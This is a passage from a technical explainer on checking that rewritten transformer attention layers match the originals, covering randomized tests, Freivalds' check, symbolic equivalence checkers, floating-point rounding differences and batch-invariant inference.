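| GPT-2 medium | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 |

Fine-tuning adapted the models without LayerNorm to this kind of text, which is the only reason they perform better than the originals here. They perform worse than the control by 0.014 to 0.067, and longer training did not close this gap.

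Models with a small difference in average loss can still behave very differently on particular inputs. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the original GPT-2 XL has a mean loss of 2.44, while the version without LayerNorm has a mean loss of 130.2. The medians are close, at 1.01 and 1.09. The difference in means comes from a handful of sequences on which the new model is confidently wrong. After Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the new model's mean loss fell to 2.40. In a later workshop version, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) replaced the claim that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role" with the milder claim that it is not required for comparable performance.

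Fine-tuning therefore produces a new model, not a rewrite of the old one, so a numerical check between the two would correctly fail. However, some approximations become exact in the new model. One common method estimates a head's direct effect on the logits by holding the final $\sigma$ fixed. Its average error was 49% of the average true effect in the original GPT-2 small and 0% in the version without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues caution against applying conclusions about the new model to the original, because the internals of the two models are similar but not identical.

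### Conditions and preserved quantities

The last column lists what a check can compare directly.

| Rewrite | Condition for exactness | Quantity preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Factored form with $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ | No rotation or normalization between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$; biases included through a constant 1 | Scores, attention pattern, head output |
| Omitting the key bias | No rotary embedding, normalized keys, score cap or sink | Attention pattern, not scores |
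| Folding value biases | Attention weights add up to 1 | Layer output, not single-head outputs |
| One $W_{QK}$ per offset | Rotary embedding with matching direction and pairing | Scores |
| Merged matrices with grouped queries | Correct group for each head | Scores, head output |
| $W_{QK}$ with normalized queries and keys | Division by both sizes kept | Scores |
| Factored form with capped scores | Same cap in both versions, applied before the mask | Capped scores, attention pattern |
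| Merging in latent attention | Only the part without rotation; inner normalization kept | Scores, head output |
| Folding LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Every matrix that follows the normalization includes the gain | Queries, keys and values |
| Centering the writing weights | LayerNorm, not RMSNorm, before every layer and the unembedding | Layer inputs after LayerNorm; residual stream minus its mean |
| Centering the unembedding | No soft cap on the final logits | Log-probabilities, not logits |
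| Refactoring $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | No rotary embedding or normalization of queries and keys | Scores, not queries or keys |
| Refactoring $W_V$ and $W_O$ | Value biases folded; separate $W_V$ for each head | $W_{OV}$ and layer output, not values |
| Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning | Never exact | Average loss, approximately and on familiar text |

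## Why a few test inputs can be enough, and which inputs to choose

Agreement on perhaps a few dozen random token vectors can be strong evidence that two layers compute the same function on all of the infinitely many possible inputs. This is because a wrong rewrite agrees with the original only on very rare inputs, which a random draw almost never hits.

### The score for one pair of tokens

Let $W_{QK}$ be the merged matrix that the rewritten program actually stores, right or wrong, and let

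$$D = W_{QK} - W_QW_K^\top$$

be its error. For two tokens with vectors $x$ and $y$, the rewritten score differs from the original by $xDy^\top$ before scaling.

Suppose $D$ is not zero and every coordinate of $x$ and $y$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The vectors $y$ with $Dy^\top = 0$ form a subspace of lower dimension, like a plane in ordinary space, and a random $y$ falls into it with probability 0. For any other $y$, the difference $xDy^\top$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$, so it is normally distributed and is exactly 0 with probability 0.

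Its typical size is also known. When one squares $xDy^\top$ and averages over all draws, the cross terms vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(xDy^\top)^2\big] = \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^2 = \lVert D\rVert_F^2.$$

The square root of this sum, $\lVert D\rVert_F$, is the Frobenius norm of $D$. In the two-token head worked by hand earlier, transposing $W_{QK}$ by mistake gives

$$D = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 3\\ -3 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad xDy^\top = 3(x_1y_2 - x_2y_1), \qquad \lVert D\rVert_F = \sqrt{18} \approx 4.24.$$

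The difference is zero only if $x$ and $y$ lie on the same line through the origin. This includes the case $x = y$. For every square matrix $W$, $xWx^\top = xW^\top x^\top$, so you can't detect a transposed $W_{QK}$ from a token's score with itself.

An unlucky draw can still make the difference small. Bujanović and Kressner (2020) prove in *Norm and trace estimation with random rank-one vectors* that the chance that $|xDy^\top|$ is more than 10 times smaller than $\lVert D\rVert_F$ is at most 32%, and the chance that it is more than 50 times smaller is at most 8.4%. For five pairs with no token in common, the chance that all five values are more than 50 times smaller than $\lVert D\rVert_F$ is at most about 4 in a million.

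The bound depends on the vectors' entries being normally distributed. Bujanović and Kressner point out that no such bound can hold for vectors whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. For example, if $D$ has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the difference is $x_1y_1 - x_2y_2$, which is exactly 0 for half of all such vectors.

A test on 33 tokens can catch an error in a matrix with 589,824 entries, provided the error exists before anyone draws the input. The tokens produce at most 1,089 scores, which cannot determine the matrix, so many wrong matrices would pass on any given sentence. Someone who adjusts the rewrite until it passes on one fixed input may end up with one of these, so the final test needs fresh inputs.

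### Freivalds' check and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma

Rūsiņš Freivalds used the same idea in 1977 to check a matrix product without recomputing it. To test whether $AB = C$ for $n \times n$ matrices, his method sets each entry of a vector $\omega$ independently to 0 or 1 with equal probability, then compares $A(B\omega)$ with $C\omega$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, while computing $AB$ the usual way takes $n^3$. In exact arithmetic, the test always passes if $AB = C$. Otherwise, it passes with probability at most 1/2, and the probability that it passes $k$ independent repetitions is at most $2^{-k}$.

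A single wrong entry is enough to give the bound of 1/2. Let $\Delta = AB - C$ have a nonzero entry in column $j$ of some row. Once coin flips have set every coordinate of $\omega$ except the $j$-th, that row of $\Delta\omega$ equals a fixed number plus either 0 or the nonzero entry. At most one of these two equally likely outcomes is zero.

Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give an example that shows why the vector should be random. They take

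$$C = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C' = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 5\\ 6 & 7\end{pmatrix},$$

where $C'$ is $C$ with its columns swapped. Both matrices have row sums 11 and 13 and column sums 12 and 12, so a comparison of sums accepts the swap. Freivalds' check misses it for $\omega = (0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and detects it for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which is exactly the worst case of 1/2. People who compare two attention outputs by printing their sums or means run the same risk with swapped coordinates or heads.

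Ji and colleagues replace the coin tosses with normally distributed numbers. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product then has probability 0 of passing even one test. On a computer, the comparison must allow for rounding differences up to some $\epsilon$, and the probability of a false pass is at most $2\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ can be the length of the longest row of $\Delta$. If that row is 1,000 times as long as $\epsilon$, the bound is 0.08%. If the error is smaller than $\epsilon$, the bound is too weak to be useful.

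In practice, a difference therefore counts as nonzero only if it is above the noise floor, the difference that rounding alone produces. Suppose one entry of a 768 by 768 $W_{QK}$ is wrong by the typical size of an entry. The scores then change by about 1/768 of their typical size, or 0.13%. This is far above the unit roundoff of fp32 but below that of bf16, which is 0.39%, so a check in bf16 could easily miss the error.

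Freivalds' bound is a special case of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Take a polynomial that is not identically zero, with total degree $d$, and draw each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set $S$ of numbers. The lemma then gives

$$\Pr[\text{the polynomial equals } 0] \le \frac{d}{|S|}.$$

Each entry of $\Delta\omega$ is a polynomial of degree 1 and $|S| = 2$, so the bound is 1/2. A score difference $xDy^\top$ has degree 2, since every term multiplies a coordinate of $x$ by a coordinate of $y$. With two possible values per coordinate, the bound is 1, which is uninformative, but with 1,001 values it is 0.2%.

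The lemma also leads to a test of the score code that involves no rounding. The test uses random integers from −3 to 3 as the weights and random integers from −500 to 500 as the entries of $X$. For a head of GPT-2 small's size, no intermediate result in either form exceeds about $8.5 \times 10^{13}$, and fp64 represents every integer up to $9 \times 10^{15}$ exactly. Dividing by 8 is also exact, so the two forms must produce the same scores bit for bit, and any difference is a mistake in the code. The test checks the program, not the trained weights, and it covers only the steps before the softmax, whose exponentials need rounding.

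### From the scores to the whole layer

The layer's output is a real-analytic function of $X$, although the softmax keeps it from being a polynomial. Real-analytic means that near every point, the function equals its Taylor series around that point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products, compositions and quotients, as long as no denominator reaches zero. The softmax's denominator is a sum of exponentials, which is always positive, and the small constant in LayerNorm and RMSNorm keeps their denominators positive too.

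The difference between two such layers is also real-analytic. Unless it is zero everywhere, its zeros form a set of measure zero, so a random draw from a normal distribution hits one with probability 0. In one variable, this is because the zeros cannot accumulate at a point. If they did, every coefficient of the Taylor series there would be 0, and the function would be zero everywhere. With several variables, the same argument works along one coordinate at a time.

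If two attention layers agree exactly on one random input, then with probability 1 they are the same function. This holds only under certain conditions, which account for most of the blind spots below.

- It holds for one text length at a time. The layer on 10 tokens and the layer on 5,000 tokens are separate functions, and the code may treat them differently.
- It does not hold for operations with a sharp threshold. Some models clip queries, keys and values to a fixed range, and a rewrite without the clipping agrees with the original on every input that stays within the range.
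- It guarantees a difference, but not a large one.

Because of the last condition, even a long series of random tests can miss an error. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a GPU program that should have added 64 numbers for each output but skipped a step and added only half of them. The result then went through GELU, a function that is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. With the usual random inputs, even the half sums were so negative that GELU returned almost 0 for both the half and full sums. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference between the correct and incorrect results was 0.0005, while the test accepted differences up to 0.01.

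The softmax can hide errors in a similar way. In the hand-worked head, token 2 has scores 1 and −0.5. If all inputs are 10 times larger, the scores become 100 and −50, and the pattern is (1, 0) to more than 60 decimal places. A rewrite whose scores are 20% too small produces practically the same pattern. If all inputs are 100 times smaller, the pattern is nearly (0.5, 0.5), and transposing $W_{QK}$ changes each weight by only 0.00004. Test inputs should therefore be scaled so that the attention weights are neither nearly equal nor concentrated on one token.

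### What particular inputs cannot reveal

In a layer without attention sinks, a single-token input cannot test $W_{QK}$, the scale or the rotation, because the token's attention weight is 1 whatever its score, as for token 1 in the hand-worked head. Several identical vectors, such as an $X$ filled with ones, cannot test them either, because every token has the same value vector and any weighted average of identical vectors is that vector.

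Inputs whose coordinates sum to zero cannot reveal a difference along the all-ones direction, meaning a constant added to a whole column of a weight matrix. This is why the weights that follow a LayerNorm can be centered. But a tester who feeds mean-zero vectors to a model with RMSNorm will accept centered weights that are wrong for that model. Inputs with independent normal coordinates avoid this problem because their sum is almost never exactly zero. However, they can cause a false alarm in a LayerNorm model if the tester inserts them after the normalization, where real inputs always have mean zero. Drawing a random residual stream and letting both versions normalize it prevents this.

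When the key bias cancels in the softmax, as it does in GPT-2, omitting it changes neither the attention pattern nor the output on any input. It changes only the raw scores, so the omission is a mistake only if someone plans to interpret them. Testing on a newly created layer instead of a trained one can also hide errors. The new layer's biases often start at 0 and its normalization gains at 1, in which case a rewrite that ignores them passes on every input.

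Short inputs don't test behavior that begins only at a certain length. Some layers use a sliding window, in which each token draws only on the most recent $w$ tokens, so the windowed mask is identical to the ordinary one for texts of up to $w$ tokens. Other models rescale positions or scores beyond a certain length. Rotary embedding has a milder version of the problem. In a head of width 64, the slowest pair of coordinates turns by only 0.004 radians over 30 tokens, so a mistake in that pair hardly changes the scores of a short sentence.

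*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) describes Emerge, a tool that compares a model's code in Hugging Face's Transformers library with its code in vLLM, a library for serving models at high speed. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs. It missed two of the remaining three, one in Mistral's sliding window and one in Phi-3.5's long-text version of rotary embedding, because the test inputs never triggered that code.

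The tool also found 8 new issues, 7 of which concern attention. In one, vLLM lacked the score scaling that the first Qwen models use for long texts. This bug appears in the default configuration, but only beyond the base context length. In another, vLLM ignored OLMoE's setting for clipping queries, keys and values. In three more, some attention code silently ignored an option for the score scale in GPT-2 and related models. Changing the inputs would not have exposed those three, because the default settings hide them. A rewrite that is supposed to work for several configurations needs a test for each one.

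### A set of inputs that covers the gaps

Where possible, the first comparison should be between the matrices themselves. Multiplying $W_Q$ by $W_K^\top$ takes about 38 million multiplications per head in GPT-2 small, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Comparing the product with the stored $W_{QK}$ entry by entry covers all inputs. It also exposes the single wrong entry that changed the scores by only 0.13%, because the error in that entry is as large as the entry itself. The same check works for $W_{OV}$. The reference product has to be computed from the original weights with separate code, or it will repeat the mistake the comparison is meant to find.

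If a program returns only the result of a linear step, feeding it the identity matrix as $X$ recovers the weights, because $IW = W$.

Showing that the matrices match does not test the scale, mask, softmax, rotation or normalization. The following inputs test these, each run on trained weights with every head compared.

| Input | Mistakes that it can expose |
|---|---|
| Random normal residual stream, 30 or more tokens, at a scale that gives spread-out attention weights | Most errors in matrices, scale, mask, biases and head grouping; wrong direction of rotation |
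| The same, with a constant added to every coordinate | Weights centered for a model with RMSNorm |
| The same, several times larger | Missing score cap or clipping |
| A text longer than the sliding window and the base context length | Missing window, position scaling or score scaling; errors in slow rotations |
| Ordinary sentences, including a batch of different lengths | Errors in handling padding and position numbers; problems at the sizes that occur in real use |

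For the larger inputs, the test should compare the raw scores, because the softmax may hide the difference. A long text can take a lot of compute, but a short one can test the sliding window if it is set to, say, 8 tokens in both versions before running 30 tokens. This doesn't test position scaling, which may rely on stored tables that begin only at large positions.

### Random tests over finite fields

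The alternative to sampling is to prove that the program itself is correct. One approach keeps the random inputs and removes the rounding.

*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for faster versions of GPU programs and checks that each candidate computes the same function as the original. It evaluates both programs in a finite field, the integers modulo a prime $p$. Addition, multiplication and division by anything but zero are exact there, so the system can test whether the two results are equal without a tolerance for rounding error.

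To handle the exponential, Mirage chooses a second prime $q$ that divides $p - 1$ and keeps two versions of every number, one modulo $p$ and one modulo $q$. It replaces $e^s$ with $\omega^s$ modulo $p$, where $\omega$ is a random number with $\omega^q = 1$ modulo $p$, and uses the version of $s$ modulo $q$ as the exponent. This preserves the rule $e^{s+t} = e^se^t$, which rewrites of the softmax rely on.

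With $p = 7$, $q = 3$ and $\omega = 2$, for example, scores of 1 and 2 have "exponentials" 2 and 4, which add up to 6. Dividing by 6 modulo 7 is the same as multiplying by 6, so the attention weights are 12 and 24, or 5 and 3 modulo 7. Their sum is 8, which is 1 modulo 7, as it should be for a softmax.

After an exponential, only the version modulo $p$ is left, and it cannot be used as an exponent again. Mirage's method therefore covers programs made of division, operations that are linear in each input separately, and at most one exponential on any path from input to output. This includes a single attention layer but not two in a row. Wu and colleagues applied the system to grouped-query attention and to attention with normalized queries and keys, among other programs. The method does not support ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

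A correct program always passes. The theorem of Wu and colleagues limits a wrong program's chance of passing one test to roughly $1 - 1/k$, where $k$ is the number of different exponentials in the formula for the difference. With $k = 100$, it would take about 700 tests to bring this limit below 0.1%. In practice, Mirage runs one test, with $p = 227$ and $q = 113$, and compares all output entries. The theorem also requires $dk^4 < q$, where $d$ is the largest degree of the polynomials involved, and $q = 113$ satisfies this only up to $k = 3$. The guarantee therefore does not cover Mirage's test for attention over more than a few tokens. Wu and colleagues report seeing no wrong program pass, and they plan to add a stronger check for the final result of each search.

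### Symbolic equivalence checkers

The GPU program with the missing half of its sum comes from a study of Dirigo, a checker that doesn't use random inputs. Dirigo picks one entry of the output and traces it back to the inputs in both programs, which gives a formula for the entry from each program. It then uses a solver, a program for logical and arithmetic constraints, to check whether any input makes the two formulas differ. If the solver proves that none does, the entry is correct for all inputs. Repeating this for every entry verifies the whole program.

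Biberstein and colleagues ran Dirigo on 6,988 AI-written GPU programs that had all passed a comparison with a reference on random inputs.

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Bug found | 600 |
| No difference in the entries checked (at least 5) | 3,341 |
| Out of time | 1,175 |
| Unsupported features | 1,872 |

They showed that 1,646 programs were correct at every output entry. The 600 bugs are weaker evidence against random testing than their number suggests, because 374 of them broke the rules of GPU programming, for instance because parallel threads read and wrote the same memory in no fixed order. Such a program may give different results for the same input, so the argument from analytic functions doesn't apply to it. The other 226 computed the wrong function, and Dirigo found an input that proved this for each one. It found 218 of them at the first output entry it examined.

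The rate of 8.6% doesn't apply to attention rewrites. The dataset contains many near-copies, and its programs are custom GPU code that combines a few operations, such as convolutions. Memory errors are much more likely in such code than in a few lines of PyTorch.

Emerge comes closer to the case of attention. It runs both implementations, looks for matching intermediate results, and proposes a rule to explain each match, such as "this operation equals that one with a transposed weight". It proves the rule with a solver if it can and otherwise tests it on random inputs. Zhan and colleagues used it to match complete models from five families, including GPT-2 and Llama, in 11 to 350 seconds each. The solver proved 64 of the 86 rules. The other 22 were only tested on random inputs, and they include the rules for fused attention code, which performs all the steps of attention in one operation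 that the solver cannot analyze internally. The evidence for the attention step is therefore the same kind that an ordinary numerical check provides.

Dirigo also treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, which Biberstein and colleagues list as a limitation. This lets it accept correct programs that add numbers in a different order, but it cannot detect a loss of precision. If a rewritten layer summed its scores in bf16 where the original used fp32, both Dirigo and Mirage's test over finite fields would accept the two versions as equivalent. Finding that kind of error requires running both versions in the formats they will actually use.

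## Why two correct computations give different bits

The standard and factored forms of a head perform different operations, so a computer rounds different intermediate numbers in each.

### A head that keeps three digits

The smallest example has one token, a residual stream of width 1 and a head width of 1, so every matrix is a single number. The token attends only to itself with weight 1, so the output is $xW_VW_O$. Let $x = 1.11$, $W_V = 2.22$ and $W_O = 3.35$, and let the machine round to three significant decimal digits after every multiplication.

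| Form | First product | Rounded | Second product | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: (1.11 × 2.22) × 3.35 | 2.4642 | 2.46 | 8.241 | 8.24 |
| Factored: 1.11 × (2.22 × 3.35) | 7.437 | 7.44 | 8.2584 | 8.26 |

The exact value is about 8.255. All four roundings are correct, but the factored form relies on associativity, and rounded multiplication is not associative. The factored result is closer here, but swapping 1.11 and 3.35 gives 8.26 for the standard form and 8.24 for the factored form. A difference between the two therefore doesn't show which is more accurate.

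Rounded addition can give different totals when the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Between 1 and 2, bf16 values are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step (0.0039), so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is less than half a step and is rounded away, so the total stays at 1. In fp32, both orders give the same bits. But for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the last bit depends on the order even in fp32.

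*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, September 2025) gives a more extreme case. Its example program shuffles the eight numbers $\pm 1$, $\pm 10^{-2}$, $\pm 10^{-5}$ and $\pm 10^{-10}$ 10,000 times and adds them up in each order. The exact sum is always 0, but the program gets 102 different results, the largest about $8.3 \times 10^{-17}$.

Rounded addition still satisfies $a + b = b + a$, so swapping the first two terms of a sum doesn't change the result, but moving a later term may. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that this can give an attention layer information about word order. In exact arithmetic, a layer without a mask or any position information treats its input as an unordered collection. With rounding, some weights let the layer identify the order of the tokens from the third one on,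 provided all tokens are different. Park and colleagues construct these weights deliberately, so the proof doesn't show that trained models do this.

### Which numbers each form rounds

In GPT-2 small, every entry of a matrix product is a sum of 64 or 768 products, and the mixing step sums at most $n$ terms for a text of $n$ tokens. The two forms arrange these sums differently.

| Quantity | Standard form | Factored form |
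|---|---|---|
| Merged matrices, computed once | None | 64 terms per entry |
| Score for one pair of tokens | 768 terms per entry of the query and key, then 64 | 768 terms per entry of $x_iW_{QK}$, then 768 |
| Head output | 768 terms per entry of the values, up to $n$ for the mix, then 64 | 768 terms per entry of $XW_{OV}$, then up to $n$ for the mix |

Apart from the mix, the standard form computes the output with 768-term sums followed by 64-term sums, and the factored form reverses that order. The standard form rounds 64 values per token. The factored form never computes those values, but rounds the 589,824 entries of $W_{OV}$ and then 768 numbers per token.

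Controlling the order of addition therefore can't make the two forms agree. If a machine could add every sum exactly and round only the total, two programs for the same matrix product would match bit for bit, but the standard and factored forms would still differ. The three-digit head shows this, since it contains no additions.

### How far a sum can drift

Adding $K$ numbers one after another takes $K-1$ additions. The first number passes through all of them, and each addition multiplies the running total by a factor $1+\delta$ with $|\delta| \le u$. The number's contribution can therefore end up with a relative error of about $(K-1)u$, and the contributions of later numbers with less. For the computed sum $\hat s$ and the exact sum $s$, this gives

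$$|\hat s - s| \lesssim (K-1)\,u \sum_{i=1}^K |x_i|.$$

A program can instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and so on. In this balanced tree, no number passes through more than $\lceil \log_2 K\rceil$ additions, and this count replaces $K-1$ in the bound. Hallman and Ipsen (2022), in *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation*, prove a version for any order of addition. It depends on the height $h$ of the tree that records which partial sums the program adds to which:

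$$|\hat s - s| \le (1+u)^h\,h\,u\sum_{i=1}^K|x_i|.$$

Many libraries take an approach in between, adding up blocks of fixed size and then adding the block totals. With blocks of $b$ numbers, a number passes through at most $b + K/b - 2$ additions. *Numerical stability of algorithms at extreme scale and low precisions* (Higham, 2022) shows that a block size near $\sqrt K$ gives the smallest bound. For the 768-term sums of GPT-2 small, the factors in front of $\sum|x_i|$, leaving out $(1+u)^h$, are as follows.

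| Way of adding 768 numbers | Factor | fp32 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, worst case | $767u$ | $4.6\times10^{-5}$ | 3.0 |
| 24 blocks of 32, worst case | $54u$ | $3.2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.21 |
| Balanced tree, worst case | $10u$ | $6.0\times10^{-7}$ | 0.039 |
| One after another, typical growth | $\sqrt{768}\,u \approx 28u$ | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | 0.11 |

In a dot product, the multiplication in each term adds one more rounding, so the sequential bound becomes $Ku$. Higham notes that this bound holds for any order of summation. Many processors avoid the extra rounding with a fused multiply-add, which computes $a + bc$ and rounds once.

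At 3.0 for bf16, the bound doesn't guarantee even the sign of the result. Including the omitted factor $(1+u)^h$, which is negligible in fp32, would make the bound about 20 times larger. Yet machine-learning programs routinely get usable answers from long dot products of 16-bit numbers, partly because the hardware usually adds the products in fp32 and rounds to 16 bits only at the end. In that case, the large bf16 errors come mainly from rounding the stored results, which changes each by at most 0.39%.

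Rounding errors also tend to cancel. Mary points out in *A New Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* that the worst case requires all errors to have the largest possible size and the same sign. If the errors are independent random numbers with mean zero, the central limit theorem implies that their total grows like $\sqrt K\,u$ and stays below three times that value about 99.7% of the time. Numerical analysts had long used this as a rule of thumb when Higham and Mary (2019) turned it into a theorem under that assumption in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*. Hallman and Ipsen's corresponding result for a balanced tree replaces $\sqrt K$ with the square root of the tree's height.

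The assumption that rounding errors tend to cancel can fail. Adding 768 ones one after another in bf16, with the running total also in bf16, gives 256, a third of the correct answer. The format can represent every whole number up to 256 but only even ones from there to 512. The sum 256 + 1 is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Every later addition rounds down in the same way, so the errors accumulate. Adding the ones pairwise in a balanced tree gives exactly 768.

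All these bounds are relative to the sum of the magnitudes, not to the result. A score usually adds positive and negative products that largely cancel, so its own relative error can be much larger than the values in the table. Hallman and Ipsen show that the error is approximately the sum of each partial sum times its rounding error. A sum whose partial sums grow large before cancelling therefore loses more digits than one whose partial sums stay small. Two correct results can lie on opposite sides of the exact value, so they can differ by up to twice the bound, which matters when choosing a tolerance.

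### Changes that leave the mathematics alone

Two programs can also give different bits when they compute the same form. Most of the following causes appear on PyTorch's page on numerical accuracy, last updated in June 2026. A kernel here is a small program that runs on the GPU.

- Batched and single products can differ. One call may multiply the matrices of all 12 heads, while a test multiplies those of one head. PyTorch does not guarantee the same bits for that head, because the libraries it calls may use different code for the two cases.
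- A slice of a result can differ from the same operation on a slice. Summing a whole matrix and picking out one sum may give other bits than summing only the part in question.
- Softmax code normally subtracts the largest score in a row before exponentiating, to avoid overflow. The subtraction cancels in exact arithmetic. But on a three-digit machine, the mixed value of token 2 in the hand-worked head is 1.18 without it and 1.19 with it.
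- Fused kernels such as FlashAttention never store the attention pattern. They read keys and values in blocks, keep a running maximum, a running total of exponentials and a running mix of the values, and divide by the total at the end. Ordinary code divides first and mixes afterwards.
- Stored keys and values can change the blocks. Thinking Machines gives the case of 80 stored tokens, 48 new ones and blocks of 32. A kernel that handles the two groups separately needs five blocks, while one that handles all 128 tokens together needs four. A model that reads a text in pieces may therefore give different bits than one that reads it in one go.
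- TF32 is a fast mode on recent Nvidia GPUs that accepts fp32 numbers but reads only the first 10 stored bits of each significand. With the leading 1, this leaves 11 binary digits, as many as fp16 has. Even multiplying by the identity matrix can change a number in this mode, so recovering weights by feeding in the identity is exact only with TF32 off. For matrix products, PyTorch leaves it off by default.
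- Some GPUs cut intermediate totals of 16-bit products down to 16 bits for speed. PyTorch permits this for bf16 by default, and the setting `allow_bf16_reduced_precision_reduction` turns it off.
- CPUs and GPUs can give different bits for identical inputs, and so can two versions of PyTorch. On AMD's MI300 GPUs, TF32 sums round down at every addition, which gives the errors a common sign. PyTorch puts the error of Nvidia's TF32 at a half to a third of AMD's.

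Different GPU types can give different bits even when they use the same number format. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that Nvidia's tensor cores, the units that multiply small blocks of matrices, round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Some software also times several versions of a kernel on the machine it is running on and keeps the fastest, which can differ between GPUs. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on three GPU types, it chose the same version on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one of the nine. They also warn that PyTorch's TF32 switch has no effect on kernels written in Triton, a separate language for GPU programs, which uses TF32 for fp32 by default.

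### Repeatable is not the same as equal

A program is repeatable if it returns the same bits whenever it gets the same input. This is different from returning the same bits as another program. A common explanation for differing results, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, so the machine adds their contributions in an unpredictable order. This explanation does not separate the two properties.

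Thinking Machines disputes this explanation. In its test, a GPU multiplies the same two 2,048 by 2,048 bf16 matrices 1,000 times and produces the same bits every time. The order of addition is unpredictable only in kernels that use atomic additions, where threads add to a shared total as they finish. According to Thinking Machines, a language model's forward pass, the computation from input tokens to logits, normally uses no atomic additions. Each of its kernels adds in a fixed order, but that order differs between kernels.

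Two runs of the original layer may therefore agree perfectly, and this says nothing about how far a correct rewrite may deviate from it.

Equal bits do not prove that a result is correct either. *DTX* (Shashank, 2026) describes a chip design that adds in a fixed tree order, so its results are repeatable but differ from those of a sequential sum. Copying the tree into the reference program could restore equal bits, but Shashank advises against this because the chip and the reference can then share a mistake. For example, if both cut off a constant at the same digit, their bits can match even though the arithmetic is wrong. The design instead uses an fp64 reference that doesn't imitate the chip.

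### Batch invariance

A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one item does not depend on how many other items the kernel processes at the same time. Most matrix-multiplication kernels are not batch-invariant, even though each row of the product mathematically depends on only one row of the left-hand matrix. When there are many rows, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. With few rows, this would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each long sum among several cores and adds the parts at the end. The batch size therefore changes the order of addition.

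Thinking Machines demonstrates this by multiplying the first row of a 2,048 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, once alone and once together with the other 2,047 rows. The two results for that row differ by up to 1,669.25.

The difference of 1,669 is rounding error, although it looks like a bug. The entries of both matrices run evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, so every output is a sum of 4,096 products whose magnitudes add up to about 2 billion. The products nearly cancel, so the largest output is only about 1.7 million. When the products are added from first to last, the running total reaches about 1 billion, where fp32 can hold only multiples of 64. The difference is 0.1% of the largest output, but only $8\times10^{-7}$ of the sum of the magnitudes. That is about $14u$, while the worst case for a sequential sum is $4{,}095u$.

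On a public server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it, so the same prompt can produce different text even if every kernel is repeatable. Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling one at random. The runs produced 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical.

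*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results of the usual matrix product and the standard RMSNorm kernels depend on the batch size, but not on an item's position in the batch. It reports that FlashAttention-3's results depend on neither, as long as it does not split the keys among several cores. Running both versions of an attention layer on the same number of texts, padded to the same length, therefore removes one source of difference, but not the difference between the standard and the factored form.

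### From logits to text

The rounding differences in one layer pass through all later layers and reach the logits. They are usually too small to change which token is most probable, unless the top two are nearly tied.

Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens by running four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Each model ran with greedy decoding in bf16, fp16 and fp32, and at each precision in 12 configurations: two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. The table gives the standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems.

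| Model | Accuracy, bf16 | Accuracy, fp16 | Accuracy, fp32 | Answer length in tokens, bf16 | Answer length in tokens, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15% | 5.74% | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60% | 6.00% | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71% | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92% | 1.30% | 0 | 119 | 0 |

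(Yuan and colleagues print three of these zeros as numbers like $5.8\times10^{-17}$, which look like rounding errors in the calculation of the standard deviation.)

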